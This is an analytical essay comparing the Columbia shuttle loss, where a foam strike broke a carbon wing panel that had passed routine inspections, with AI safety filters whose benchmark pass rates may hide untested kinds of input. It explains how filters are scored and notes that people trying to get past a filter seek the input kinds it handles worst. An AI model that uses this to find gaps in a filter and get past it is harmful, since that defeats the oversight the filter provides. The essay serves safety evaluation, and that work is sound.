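# The Columbia disaster as a precedent for AI safety filters that pass routine tests

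## What happened to Columbia, and why compare it with an AI safety filter?

Columbia was the first NASA space shuttle to reach orbit, in 1981, and the second that NASA lost with its crew. It broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, killing the seven astronauts aboard. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the front edge of its left wing. The broken part, a curved panel of reinforced carbon, had passed all of NASA's routine inspections.

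A safety filter for an AI language model is also a protective part, but it is a trained program. It reads what people send to the model, or what the model writes in reply, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Developers test filters on standard collections of examples, and the scores are often high. The panel's record raises the question of how much a good result on routine cases reveals about the rare case that does the damage. No established literature compares the two, so the comparison is an argument that still needs to be tested.

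### From launch to break-up

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel of 13 members, investigated for nearly seven months, and its *Report Volume I* (2003) is the fullest account of the flight. The mission, STS-107, was the 113th shuttle flight and Columbia's 28th, and it carried scientific experiments. At launch, a shuttle consisted of the orbiter (the winged craft most people call "the shuttle"), two solid-fuel boosters and a large External Tank. The tank held more than 1.5 million pounds of very cold liquid propellant and was covered in insulating foam. Workers shaped some of the foam by hand, including a ramp near one of the points where the orbiter was attached to the tank.

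Columbia lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 10:39 a.m. on 16 January 2003. After 57 seconds it flew through a sharp change in the wind, but investigators who later reconstructed the ascent found that the aerodynamic loads on the wings had stayed at or below about 70 per cent of the design limit. At 81.7 seconds, when the shuttle was at 65,600 feet and flying at nearly two and a half times the speed of sound, a large piece of foam came off the ramp. It hit the left wing two tenths of a second later. From film of the launch, analysts estimated that the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, was tumbling at least 18 times a second, and struck at 625 to 840 feet per second (190 to 256 metres per second). Impact tests after the accident showed that such a blow could break the panel.

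Nobody noticed the strike as it happened. Photo analysts found it the day after launch, on film processed overnight. They were worried by the object's size and asked for pictures of the orbiter in space. Engineers also asked for pictures, but managers declined the requests. On the flight's second day, an object drifted away from Columbia at little more than walking pace. The Air Force found it in radar records only after the accident, and later analysis suggested a possible link to the foam strike.

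The crew learned of the strike on 23 January, a week into the flight, when Mission Control e-mailed the commander and the pilot. The message said there was "no concern for RCC or tile damage" and, because foam had hit orbiters before, "absolutely no concern for entry". The crew continued their work in orbit as planned and met all the mission's objectives.

On the morning of 1 February, the crew fired the engines to slow Columbia for its return. The people who could have recognized what happened next saw little of it.

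| Time (EST) | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:44:09 | Columbia descends through 400,000 feet, where NASA starts its re-entry clock | Crew and Mission Control |
| 8:48:39 | A sensor behind the left wing's leading edge registers more strain than on any earlier Columbia re-entry | Nobody: the reading went only to an on-board recorder |
| 8:53:46 | Debris begins to come off over California | Observers on the ground |
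| 8:54:24 | A flight controller reports the loss of four temperature sensors in the left wing | Mission Control |
| 8:59:15 | Pressure readings for both left main tyres disappear | Mission Control, and probably the crew |
| 8:59:32 | The commander's last transmission breaks off in mid-word | Mission Control |
| 9:00:18 | The orbiter breaks up | Observers on the ground |

The orbiter held its planned course through most of this because its flight control system made larger and larger corrections to offset the damage to the wing, which hid the damage. Two minutes after the first sensors failed, the guidance controller still saw nothing unusual. Others in the room suspected faulty instruments. Mission Control was still calling Columbia on the radio more than three minutes after the break-up. The dead were Rick Husband, William McCool, Michael Anderson, David Brown, Kalpana Chawla, Laurel Clark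 and Ilan Ramon.

### Tiles, panels and the hole in the wing

A returning orbiter used the atmosphere to slow down from 17,500 miles per hour, compressing the air in front of it until the air was hot enough to glow. The orbiter's structure was mostly aluminium, which loses much of its strength at around 350°F (175°C) and melts near 1,200°F (650°C). Only the thermal protection system covering the aluminium shielded it from the heat.

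Tiles covered most of the orbiter's underside. Each was a light block of silica fibres, commonly about six inches square and 90 per cent air. The tougher grades could withstand 2,300°F (1,260°C). An orbiter carried more than 20,000 tiles, which workers glued to the aluminium skin with felt pads in between. Quilted blankets protected the cooler areas higher up.

The nose and the front edges of the wings reached 2,800 to 3,000°F (up to about 1,650°C), which was too hot for tiles, so NASA used reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) there. Manufacturers made RCC by baking layers of graphite cloth and resin until the resin turned to carbon, then adding a coating to protect it from oxidation. Twenty-two RCC panels formed the leading edge of each wing. Each panel was a shell a quarter to half an inch thick and far denser than a tile. The panel alone formed the shape of that part of the wing, with a hollow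 space directly behind it instead of aluminium skin.

Columbia's tiles and carbon-carbon panels were separate parts, though popular accounts often speak of "carbon-carbon tiles". They failed in different ways, so experience with one was poor evidence about the other. A gouge in a tile could leave some insulation over the skin, whereas a hole through a panel opened straight into the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that shuttle managers had blurred the same distinction while Columbia was in orbit, and the e-mail to the crew dismissed concerns about damage to both materials in a single phrase.

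The hole caused no damage during sixteen days in orbit, because there was almost no air to enter it. Within minutes of re-entry, it did. The gas in front of a wing during re-entry is hotter than the wing's surface, and the board estimated that the air entering the cavity behind panel 8 probably exceeded 5,000°F (2,760°C). This air widened the breach and destroyed the insulation around the panel's supports. It then melted through the spar, the thin aluminium beam along the front of the wing, and began to destroy the structure inside. As Columbia descended into denser air, the forces on the weakened wing grew until the orbiter went out of control at more than 10,000 miles per hour. The crew could not have survived at that speed and height.

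This sequence is about as well established as accident findings get. Investigators separately analysed the aerodynamics, heating, sensor timeline, imagery and recovered debris (some 84,000 pieces, or 38 per cent of the orbiter), and all five lines of evidence pointed to a breach that already existed when re-entry began.

### What a safety filter is, and what its score means

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is imperfect, so many add a separate filter. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers. An output filter checks the model's answer, either as the model writes it or once it is complete, and can stop it before the user has the whole text. Some services use both.

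To build a filter, developers first define what counts as harmful, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. They then collect many harmful and innocent texts, and people or other AI models label each one using that definition. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the filter, often many millions of them, until the filter's output matches the labels as often as possible. The finished filter gives each text a score, and the service blocks texts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more innocent ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

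The filter learns its rule from training examples, and nobody can simply read that rule off from the resulting numbers. We have good reason to expect correct results on texts that resemble those examples. For a text unlike any of them, such as a request in a rare language or a home-made code, the score is an extrapolation, and only a test will show whether it is correct.

Developers run such trials with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled cases. The pass rate is the share of cases the filter handles correctly. An invented benchmark might have 1,000 texts, 900 innocent and 100 harmful. A filter that wrongly blocks five innocent texts and lets through 15 harmful ones handles 980 cases correctly, a pass rate of 98 per cent. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, is 15 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the pass rate will probably think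 better of the filter than one who sees the miss rate.

There is a further limit, which a little algebra makes plain. Suppose the benchmark contains several kinds of text. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of the cases that belongs to each kind, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of each kind that the filter handles correctly. The pass rate P is then a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

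If the benchmark has no texts of a certain kind, that kind has zero weight, and P is the same whether the filter handles all such texts correctly or none of them. The weights are different in use, and someone trying to get past the filter will look for the kind of text with the lowest p. A pass rate is therefore a sound measurement of the filter on the cases in the benchmark, but what it implies about other cases depends on how closely they resemble those.

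### Shuttle accidents in writing on AI

People who write about AI risk often cite the space shuttle, but usually the Challenger disaster rather than Columbia. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters after a freezing night. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) opens its discussion of organizational risks with that launch, as an example of negligence that cost lives without any urgent race against a rival. *AI Accidents*, from the policy research group Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Challenger among the extreme accidents that seem predictable and preventable in retrospect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) focuses on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, and draws a lesson about how not to treat a safety team. Boisjoly had warned managers of a catastrophe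 six months before the launch, and argued against launching for hours the day before.

*Organizational Risks*, a section of the online course material for AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, also uses Challenger as its shuttle accident. The book's chapter on safety engineering bears more directly on Columbia, though its lessons are general. It contrasts models that trace an accident to a failed component with models that look at the whole system, and reports the view, from the second group, that high reliability is not enough for safety. Its recommendation that operators know what operating conditions the designers assumed, so that they can recognize when the system has left them, could have been written about Columbia. The chapter also covers tail events, which are rare but extreme enough to dominate the total harm.

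Two works from 2026 come closer to the question of test scores. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) study Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization gradually comes to accept a departure from its own safety norms because nothing bad has followed so far. They argue that AI companies treat benchmark performance as evidence of safety, although systems with good results have repeatedly shown worrying behaviour that the benchmarks were not designed to detect. One could make nearly the same complaint about the inspections of Columbia's panels. However, their evidence about AI comes from reading published work, and they are more interested in why organizations accept benchmark results as evidence of safety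 than in what a given test covers.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts delegating safety to filters and guard models as one form of an old error, the belief that safe components add up to a safe system. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.) The paper supports distrust of pass rates, but it also gives a reason not to compare a panel with a filter. On its view, accidents arise from the interaction of parts, people and incentives, so a study of one part will miss most of the cause. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board would have had some sympathy with this view, since its report gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam.

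People outside spaceflight have studied the Columbia disaster itself, and they too have mostly looked for lessons about culture. In *Self evaluation tool*, Jones, Frank and colleagues turned the board's findings into questions about organizational culture for the process industries, which include chemical plants and refineries.

The preference for Challenger has a drawback, because the two accidents differ in whether anyone knew enough to judge the danger, and that matters most for a safety filter. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, knew that cold made it more dangerous, and said so, but managers overrode them. Before Columbia's last launch, NASA knew that foam came off the tank but had never measured what a large piece would do to an RCC panel. Listening to the engineers might have produced the pictures they wanted, but NASA would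 still have lacked that measurement.

### Three claims to test

The comparison between the panel and the filter rests on three claims, each of which could be true of one but not the other.

1. *The component passed its routine checks.* For the panel these were the inspections that NASA made as standard between flights, and for a filter they are the usual benchmarks. If panels had been failing inspection and flying anyway, Columbia would be a case of ignored results, with little to teach about the tests.

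2. *The checks did not cover the load that broke it.* A load here is whatever a component has to withstand in use, which means a blow in the case of the panel and an input in the case of the filter. The claim holds for filters only if the inputs that defeat them differ in some identifiable way from the ones in the benchmarks. A filter that missed the same small share of every kind of harmful text would be imperfect, but its pass rate would not be misleading anyone.

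3. *The weakness stayed unseen until the loss.* This is the shakiest of the three on the AI side. Researchers attack filters on purpose and publish what gets through, while nobody fired a large piece of foam at an RCC panel until Columbia and its crew were gone.

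## How could a piece of foam break a carbon panel?

Most people in the shuttle programme found it implausible that foam could seriously damage the front edge of a wing. The foam weighed 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, about 1/26 as much as water, while the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) in the panels weighed about 100. This disbelief continued after the accident and was one reason the Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided to fire foam at real panels instead of relying on calculation. The tests showed that foam could break them.

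### A material made for heat

To make a panel, workers soaked graphite-impregnated rayon cloth in resin and laid it in a mould, one layer (or ply) at a time. Each panel needed its own mould because the shape of the wing changes along its length. The workers cured, trimmed and drilled the part, then packed it in coke and fired it in a furnace, which turned it to carbon. Three times, they soaked it in furfuryl alcohol and refired it to make the carbon denser. A typical panel had 19 plies and was 0.233 inches (5.9 millimetres) thick.

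Manufacturers then gave the panel a protective coating by heating it in argon, at up to 3,000°F, until its outermost layers turned into silicon carbide, a hard ceramic. The coating was only 0.02 to 0.04 inches thick. Silicon carbide and carbon shrink by different amounts as they cool, which left the coating covered in fine fissures called craze cracks. Workers filled the pores with a silicon compound and the craze cracks with a sealant. Everyone who worked with RCC knew that every panel flew with cracks in its surface.

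The material was excellent for its intended job. It kept reasonable strength from −250°F to 3,000°F and expanded so little that sudden heating put little stress on it. It aged as some oxygen got through the coating on each flight and removed a little of the carbon underneath. But the board found that RCC had performed extremely well in a harsh environment over 20 years of flights.

RCC hardly stretches before it cracks, whereas aluminium can dent and still keep the air out. Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues' *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, a computer study of one of the impact tests, puts the breaking point at a strain of about 0.006, meaning that RCC fails once it has stretched by about 0.6 per cent. RCC is also considerably weaker when stretched than when squeezed. A blow from outside bends the face of the panel inwards, which squeezes the outer surface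 and stretches the inner one. The greatest stress is usually on the inside, so a crack can begin where nobody looking at the wing could see it.

A small experiment during the investigation showed that foam can break RCC if it is moving fast enough. *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*, by Melis, Pereira and colleagues, describes how NASA's Glenn Research Center fired a plug of foam at each of four RCC strips measuring 1.5 by 6 inches. Hardly any more of the material was available. The plugs were cylinders 1.25 inches across and 3 inches long, and foam of that size weighs only two or three grams. At 397 feet per second, the strip survived with no damage detectable by eye or ultrasound. At 555 and 600 feet per second, the strips cracked part of the way through. At 695, less than twice the speed that caused no detectable damage, the last strip broke in two. Four strips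 are too few to establish a threshold speed, especially as RCC varies from piece to piece.

### Why the foam was moving so fast

The foam was travelling with the shuttle at about 2,300 feet per second when it came loose. The air slowed it to about 1,500 feet per second in 0.16 seconds, a deceleration of roughly 150 times the acceleration due to gravity. The shuttle did not slow down, so the wing hit the foam from behind at about 800 feet per second. After more detailed analysis, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the impact speed at about 775 feet per second, or 528 miles per hour.

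The foam's lightness made it seem harmless, but it also made the foam slow down so quickly that the wing struck it at high speed. Engineers describe this effect with the ballistic coefficient, which compares an object's weight with the drag on it. A block of foam has a low coefficient and almost stops in the air, while a cannonball has a high one and keeps most of its speed. A denser piece of the same size would have kept up with the shuttle better and hit the wing more slowly, though with more mass. Smaller pieces of foam can hit an orbiter even faster, at up to 2,500 feet per second, according to *Dynamic Impact Tolerance of Shuttle RCC Leading Edge Panels Using LS-DYNA*, by Fasanella, Jackson and colleagues.

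### Why the angle mattered

The foam was flying almost parallel to the orbiter's body, so the angle at which it met the wing depended on which part it hit. James Walker of Southwest Research Institute, a contract laboratory in San Antonio, Texas, worked out the consequences in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003). Only the part of the speed perpendicular to the surface presses on it. If the foam's path makes an angle θ with the surface, that part is

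v⊥ = v sin θ

The angle between the foam's path and the flat underside of the wing was about five degrees. The leading edge curves upwards, so the angle increased towards the front. It was 10 to 20 degrees on the part of panel 8 where analysts thought the foam had struck, and as much as 45 degrees at the foremost point of some panels. The table applies the formula to a 1.67-pound block at 777 feet per second, the weight and speed used in the decisive test. The last column includes only the energy from motion perpendicular to the surface.

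| Angle | Where it applies | Perpendicular speed | Energy of that motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | Tiles under the wing | 68 ft/s | 120 foot-pounds |
| 10° | Panel 8, low estimate | 135 ft/s | 470 foot-pounds |
| 20° | Panel 8, high estimate | 266 ft/s | 1,800 foot-pounds |
| 25.1° | Test on panel 8 | 330 ft/s | 2,800 foot-pounds |
| 45° | Foremost point of some panels | 549 ft/s | 7,800 foot-pounds |

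Foam did little damage to the shuttle's tiles when it struck at shallow angles. Before testing the panels, engineers fired five large blocks of foam at tiles mounted on a landing-gear door, at angles between 5 and 13 degrees. Three shots left small gouges at the edges of tiles, and two left no damage. Kerr, in *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System*, an account from NASA's Johnson Space Center, judged none of the damage critical. Tiles are far softer than RCC, but Walker calculated that foam would start to crush one only at a speed of about 224 feet per second perpendicular to its surface. A block traveling at 775 feet per second would reach that only if it struck at nearly 17 degrees or if its spin added to its perpendicular speed. A strike a little further back on the wing might therefore have done only minor damage.

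The pressure on the panel was modest. Foam crushes at about 32 pounds per square inch, roughly the pressure in a car tyre, and once crushing starts, the pressure rises only slowly with impact speed. For the perpendicular speeds that mattered, between 135 and 330 feet per second, Walker calculated pressures of only 40 to 65 pounds per square inch. But a large block spreads that pressure over a large area. Over 193 square inches, the greatest contact area in the panel 8 test, it produces a force of more than four tons, which built up in about two thousandths of a second.

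A strike at a shallower angle could sometimes be more dangerous. The panel was most curved where the angle was steepest, and a strongly curved shell carries a load well, as a dome does. In calculations for panel 6, Walker moved the point of impact six inches down, towards the flatter part. The peak load fell from 4,680 to 4,290 pounds, but the highest stress in the ribs (the walls along the sides of the panel) rose from 24,400 to 30,100 pounds per square inch.

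### The energy and the requirement

The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. In American engineering units, the mass of a 1.67-pound block is 1.67 ÷ 32.2, or about 0.0519 slugs, which gives

E = ½ × 0.0519 × 777² ≈ 15,700 foot-pounds

This is about 21,000 joules (a foot-pound is the energy needed to lift one pound by one foot). Much of that energy came from motion along the panel's surface, which did little to bend it. At the test's angle of 25.1 degrees, the share from motion perpendicular to the surface was sin² 25.1°, or 0.18, which is about 2,800 foot-pounds.

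NASA had required the leading edge to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds, the energy the same block of foam would gain by falling one millimetre. The total energy in the test was about 2.6 million times the requirement, and the perpendicular part was about 470,000 times. The second figure depends on how the angle is measured on a curved surface. Walker averaged it over the whole area of contact and got 17.5 degrees, which would give about 1,400 foot-pounds, still more than 200,000 times the requirement.

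These ratios measure how far the strike exceeded what the designers had assumed, not how far it exceeded the panel's actual strength, which nobody knew. The figure of 0.006 foot-pounds was never an estimate of what a panel could take. The requirements stated that the leading edge did not have to withstand debris or ice, on the grounds that neither would pose a threat during launch. The board concluded that the original specification called for essentially no impact resistance.

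### Firing foam at real panels

The tests took place at Southwest Research Institute, which had a large compressed-nitrogen gun for studying bird strikes on aircraft. Engineers fitted the gun with a rectangular barrel 35 feet long and built a copy of part of the wing's leading edge in front of it. The copy had places for panels 5 to 10 and some 200 sensors. The engineers filmed the impacts at 2,000 to 7,000 frames per second.

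Workers made the projectiles from the same type of foam as the ramp on Columbia's tank, spraying it by hand in layers as they had for the ramp. Each block measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and weighed 1.67 pounds, the best match to the film and to calculations of the foam's path. The gun could not spin a block as the real piece had spun, so engineers added three degrees to the angle of impact. They also could not reproduce the thin air at 65,000 feet, so Melis and colleagues fired small foam cylinders at force sensors in both ordinary air and a near-vacuum. The foam broke up differently on the rebound, but the forces were virtually identical.

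Real panels were scarce, and the investigators wanted ones that had aged about as much as those on Columbia, which was on its 28th flight. They practised first on fibreglass panels from Enterprise, a prototype orbiter that never went into space. Five practice shots helped them choose the angle and point of impact and check the sensors. They then fired only once at each RCC panel, because the material is so brittle that a first shot might have left hidden damage, which could have changed the result of a second by an unknown amount.

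The first foam shot at RCC, on 6 June 2003, cracked a panel 6 that had flown 30 times on the orbiter Discovery. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that the crack was three inches long, but the board's final figure was 5.5 inches. The crack ran through the rib at one side of the panel. The neighbouring T-seal, a strip of RCC that covers the gap between two panels, also cracked, and the impact opened a slit between the panel and the seal and forced foam into it. The test refuted the belief that foam could not damage RCC, but it did not explain the loss of Columbia. The board judged that, unless the crack had grown, it would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious damage.

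On 7 July the engineers fired foam at a panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown 26 times. The foam went through it, leaving a hole about 16 by 17 inches and cracks up to 11 inches long. Harwood (2003), in *Foam impact test blows hole in shuttle wing panel*, reported that onlookers gasped. Scott Hubbard, the board member in charge of the testing, admitted he was very surprised. High-speed film showed the panel's face bend inwards by more than an inch before it began to break up, about two thousandths of a second after contact.

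In the test, three large fragments of the panel stayed inside the wing. The object that drifted away from Columbia on its second day in orbit could have been a similar fragment that lay in the wing cavity until the orbiter turned and it floated out. The two largest test fragments measured 86 and 75 square inches, while radar evidence suggested that the object measured at least 140. The board still considered the test consistent with the sighting.

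### Why one panel cracked and the other broke open

The two blocks weighed the same and their speeds differed by about one per cent, yet one left a crack and the other left a hole big enough for a person's head. Walker calculated the pressures, areas and loads in this table, and the loads are upper limits.

| | Panel 6 | Panel 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 768 ft/s | 777 ft/s |
| First contact | A lower corner of the block, near a rib | Most of the block's front edge, nearer the middle of the panel |
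| Neighbouring parts | Fibreglass | Flown RCC in positions 9 and 10 |
| Largest contact area | 110 square inches | 193 square inches |
| Average pressure at peak load | 53 pounds per square inch | 48 pounds per square inch |
| Peak load | 5,850 pounds | 9,150 pounds |
| Result | 5.5-inch crack | Hole of about 16 by 17 inches |

The main difference was how the block landed. For panel 8, engineers turned the barrel by 30 degrees so that a full edge of the block would hit the panel. The fibreglass trials had shown that this produced a greater local force. The pressure on panel 8 was slightly lower than on panel 6, but it acted on an area 75 per cent larger and closer to the middle of the panel, where the ribs gave less support.

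That pushed the stress past RCC's breaking point. From the two tests, Walker inferred that large cracks form at around 28,000 to 30,000 pounds per square inch. The calculated stress in panel 6 peaked at 29,200 in the rib, which cracked, and at 26,800 in the face, which held. In panel 8 the stress in the face would have reached 43,200 if the face had not broken first. This account is coherent, but the tests don't independently confirm it, because Walker's breaking stress comes from the same two tests it is used to explain.

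Other differences may have contributed. Panel 8 was larger than panel 6 and had a more complex curve, and its face broke while its thicker ribs survived. The board thought panel 6 might have been damaged more if all the parts next to it had been RCC instead of fibreglass. RCC also varied so much that Fasanella and colleagues used six versions of it in their computer model: weak, average and strong, each in new and flight-worn condition. Each panel was shot only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference in damage came from the material and how much from the aim.

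Foam could have made a hole in panel 6 too. When Walker repeated the calculation with the block striking lower down and spinning in the most harmful direction, the stress in the panel's face rose to 33,300 pounds per square inch, enough to break it. So whether a piece of foam left a crack or a hole could depend on a few inches' difference in where it hit or on how it was spinning.

### How closely the test matched Columbia

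The result depended heavily on the details of the test, and some of the engineers' choices favoured damage. The foam struck at a steeper angle than the 10 to 20 degrees estimated for the flight, and the difference was more than the three degrees they had allowed for spin. They also turned the block to land on its edge, although nobody knew how the real piece had been oriented. Warwick reported that investigators thought the test hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, but still within the range that could explain the accident.

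Other choices made the test less severe. The engineers considered and rejected moving the aim three inches towards panel 7, which would have raised the calculated load by about seven per cent. Walker's work on panel 6 suggested that the worst kind of spin was equivalent to about five extra degrees, but the test allowed for only three. The test also left out the vibration and air pressure of a real launch. Hubbard called the conditions average overall and said the real impact could have been somewhat more or less violent.

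The sensor readings and the debris had already pointed to a breach in panel 8, but they could not show what had made it. The test showed that foam of the right kind, size and speed could open a panel like Columbia's, though it cannot show exactly what the hole in Columbia looked like.

### Was the panel fragile?

Although foam could break the carbon panels, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the panels and their supports "remarkably tough", with a resistance to impact far beyond their specification. In tests after the accident, described by Fasanella and colleagues, 0.044-pound blocks of foam hit a panel 9 at up to 1,160 feet per second and left no detectable damage. The fastest block carried about 920 foot-pounds of energy, roughly 150,000 times the requirement.

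The panels were also brittle. Unlike a fragile object, a brittle one may take a large load, but when it breaks, it breaks suddenly and with little deformation beforehand. Fasanella and colleagues described RCC as a "tough" brittle material. An RCC panel can survive many small strikes without a mark, but that gives little indication of how much more it could take. The typical piece of foam debris weighed a fraction of a pound, and the blow on 16 January 2003 was far larger than usual.

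Calling a safety filter fragile because one prompt got past it is as uninformative as calling a panel fragile because one block of foam broke it. A useful description specifies the load and how much of it the component can take. Nobody could have given such a description for RCC before the accident. Even on the day of the panel 8 test, Hubbard told Harwood and other reporters that there were still no data showing how hard a blow had to be to break a panel.

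## What did the routine inspections check, and what did they leave untested?

Technicians inspected the RCC panels after every flight. The panel that foam broke on Columbia, panel 8 on the left wing, had a good record. It was original equipment on its 28th flight, with a predicted life of more than 50 flights. During Columbia's last overhaul, between September 1999 and March 2001, technicians removed all 22 panels from the left wing and examined them for damage, discolouration and pinholes (tiny holes in the coating). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Working Scenario* (2003), a technical appendix to its report, records that they thought some pinholes in panel 8 were too large, then measured them with an optical instrument and found them acceptable. Columbia flew one mission between that overhaul and its final flight.

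The panel passed its routine checks, so the comparison with a safety filter holds on this point. How much we can conclude from that depends on what the checks could detect.

### Before the first flight

A panel had its most thorough examination when it was new. According to a press release of 17 April from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the manufacturer tapped the part, looked it over, tracked how much weight it gained during processing, and examined it with ultrasound, X-rays and eddy currents (small electric currents that flow differently around a flaw). Engineers call such methods non-destructive evaluation because the part survives them. The manufacturer also made a flat plate alongside each part and tested the plate to destruction at several stages of production.

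These checks were good at finding manufacturing faults. To judge whether the design itself was strong enough, engineers tested the structure to 1.2 times the expected load and used analysis to certify it to the required 1.4. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's appendix states that there was too little time for other significant tests before Columbia first flew. The 40 per cent margin applied only to loads the designers expected, which excluded debris.

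The early tests also failed to show that RCC, which was designed to withstand heat, was prone to oxidation at high temperatures. Columbia therefore made its first five flights without the sealant that NASA later used to slow the oxidation.

### Between flights

After a landing, technicians looked for cracks, chips, scratches, pinholes and odd colours. They also pressed the panels with a gloved finger or hand near any cracks, and always beside the seals on panels 6 to 17, to judge whether oxygen had eaten away too much carbon under the coating. Routine inspections used none of the factory's instruments. Technicians had used ultrasound and X-rays on some flown panels, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that non-destructive tests of some flown parts had shown signs of defects that visual inspection had missed.

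During overhauls, which came years apart, technicians could reach the back of each panel and its metal fittings, but they still inspected mainly by eye. Panels 6 to 17, which included the hottest, also went back to the manufacturer for refurbishment every 18 missions. Panels 18 and 19 went back every 36, and the rest had no fixed interval. Refurbishment renewed the sealant, which slowed further oxidation, but it did not measure how much carbon a panel had already lost.

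NASA closely studied pinholes in the coating of the wings' carbon panels, which technicians first found in 1992, after Columbia's 12th flight, and later on every orbiter. Rain had washed zinc from the launch tower's primer onto the wings, where it attacked the coating during re-entry. From 1997, a panel with a pinhole less than 0.040 inches (one millimetre) across could fly up to 16 more missions, provided no carbon was exposed. Gary Grant, an engineer who worked on the panels, said at a hearing transcribed in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003) that glass formed inside the pinholes and gave the carbon some protection. Board members wanted to see underneath the pinholes, and one compared the possible hidden damage to termite damage.

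NASA relied on calculation to estimate that hidden damage. Engineers heated samples of RCC in simulated re-entries to measure how fast they lost mass, then combined those rates with the temperatures that each part of the wing reached in flight to predict how long each panel would last. NASA retired a panel when its calculated margin of strength fell below the requirement. Grant considered the models very conservative, since the early ones assumed a hundred aborted missions, whose re-entries were harsher than normal ones. But the predictions also assumed that the carbon and its metal supports were sound to begin with, so they could not reveal an unnoticed flaw in a panel.

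The table sets the checks against four ways in which a panel could be damaged or weakened.

| Check | Surface damage | Oxidation under the coating | Pinholes | Heavy blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at manufacture | Detected in new parts | Had not begun | Had not formed | Not tested |
| Visual inspection after flight | Detected if visible | Only if signs reached the surface | Detected if visible | Not tested |
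| Finger or hand pressure | Could reveal loose material | Only if the surface felt weak | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inspection at overhaul | Detected, front and back | Only if signs reached the surface | Detected and measured | Not tested |
| Refurbishment | Coating repaired | Slowed, but not measured | Filled with sealant | Not tested |
| Predicted service life | Not covered | Estimated | Not measured | Not covered |

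### An unmeasured property and an untested load

The oxidation column contains only partial answers, and the column for a heavy blow contains none. These gaps are different problems, not different degrees of poor inspection.

Each panel had a definite amount of hidden oxidation on any given day, but NASA had no routine way to measure it. Better instruments could have helped, and researchers later worked on them. *Pulse-Echo Ultrasonic Inspection System for In-Situ Nondestructive Inspection of Space Shuttle RCC* (Roach, Walkington and Rackow, 2005) describes ultrasonic equipment for inspecting panels still on the wing, and Jacobson, Wincheski and colleagues studied ways to detect cavities under cracks in the coating.

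A heavy blow was a load, and no examination of an undamaged panel could show directly what such a blow would do to it. Somebody had to strike one, or strike enough samples to support a reliable calculation. A simple formula shows the difference. Let S₀ be the largest blow of a certain kind that a new panel can take, and d the share of that strength it has lost through wear. A blow of size L breaks the panel if

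L > S₀(1 − d)

Inspectors were trying to judge how much the wing panel had deteriorated. Even if a perfect instrument had found no deterioration, they would not have known whether the panel could survive the foam strike, because nobody had measured how much impact a new panel could withstand.

NASA did some impact tests on RCC during development, in which engineers dropped or fired steel, glass, nylon and ice at the material. Grant testified that a steel ball began to damage a typical 19-ply area at about 1.4 foot-pounds. This was close to a design goal of 16 inch-pounds (about 1.3 foot-pounds), the energy of a one-pound wrench falling 16 inches. The goal was far above the formal requirement of 0.006 foot-pounds, but he said it was meant for accidents such as a dropped tool, and that nobody had designed the panel as a "protective shield". In the ice tests, the most energetic impacts destroyed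 the specimens.

These experiments did not give NASA a single impact strength that it could apply to other objects, because the results varied with the projectile, its speed and its angle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's appendix concluded that "no actual impact resistance could be defined". A single figure would have been misleading because foam spreads its force over a wider area than a steel ball does. The fastest of the small foam blocks that left no detectable damage on a panel 9 had more than 600 times the energy at which the steel ball began to cause damage.

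Routine inspections could hardly have included a heavy blow, since it might have ruined the panel. The practical alternative was to use a few panels for impact tests and apply the results to the rest, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had too few spares even for maintenance. Engineers could still test parts under gentler loads. In 1991, after inspections found cracks in 20 of the fleet's 132 T-seals, they bent a seal from Columbia's left wing 400 times, at up to 70 per cent of its breaking load. They saw no damage and put it back on the orbiter. The test helped them judge the effect of repeated bending but revealed little about the effect of a sudden blow.

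Tests of a safety filter can have both problems, because they don't measure the rule the filter learned and may not include unfamiliar kinds of request. A developer who reruns the same benchmark every month will notice if the filter gets worse at the cases in it, just as technicians noticed new pinholes, but the reruns won't test any new kinds of request.

### Which gap mattered?

A better inspection might have saved Columbia if oxidation had badly weakened panel 8, but not if foam could break even a sound panel, which inspectors would have been right to clear.

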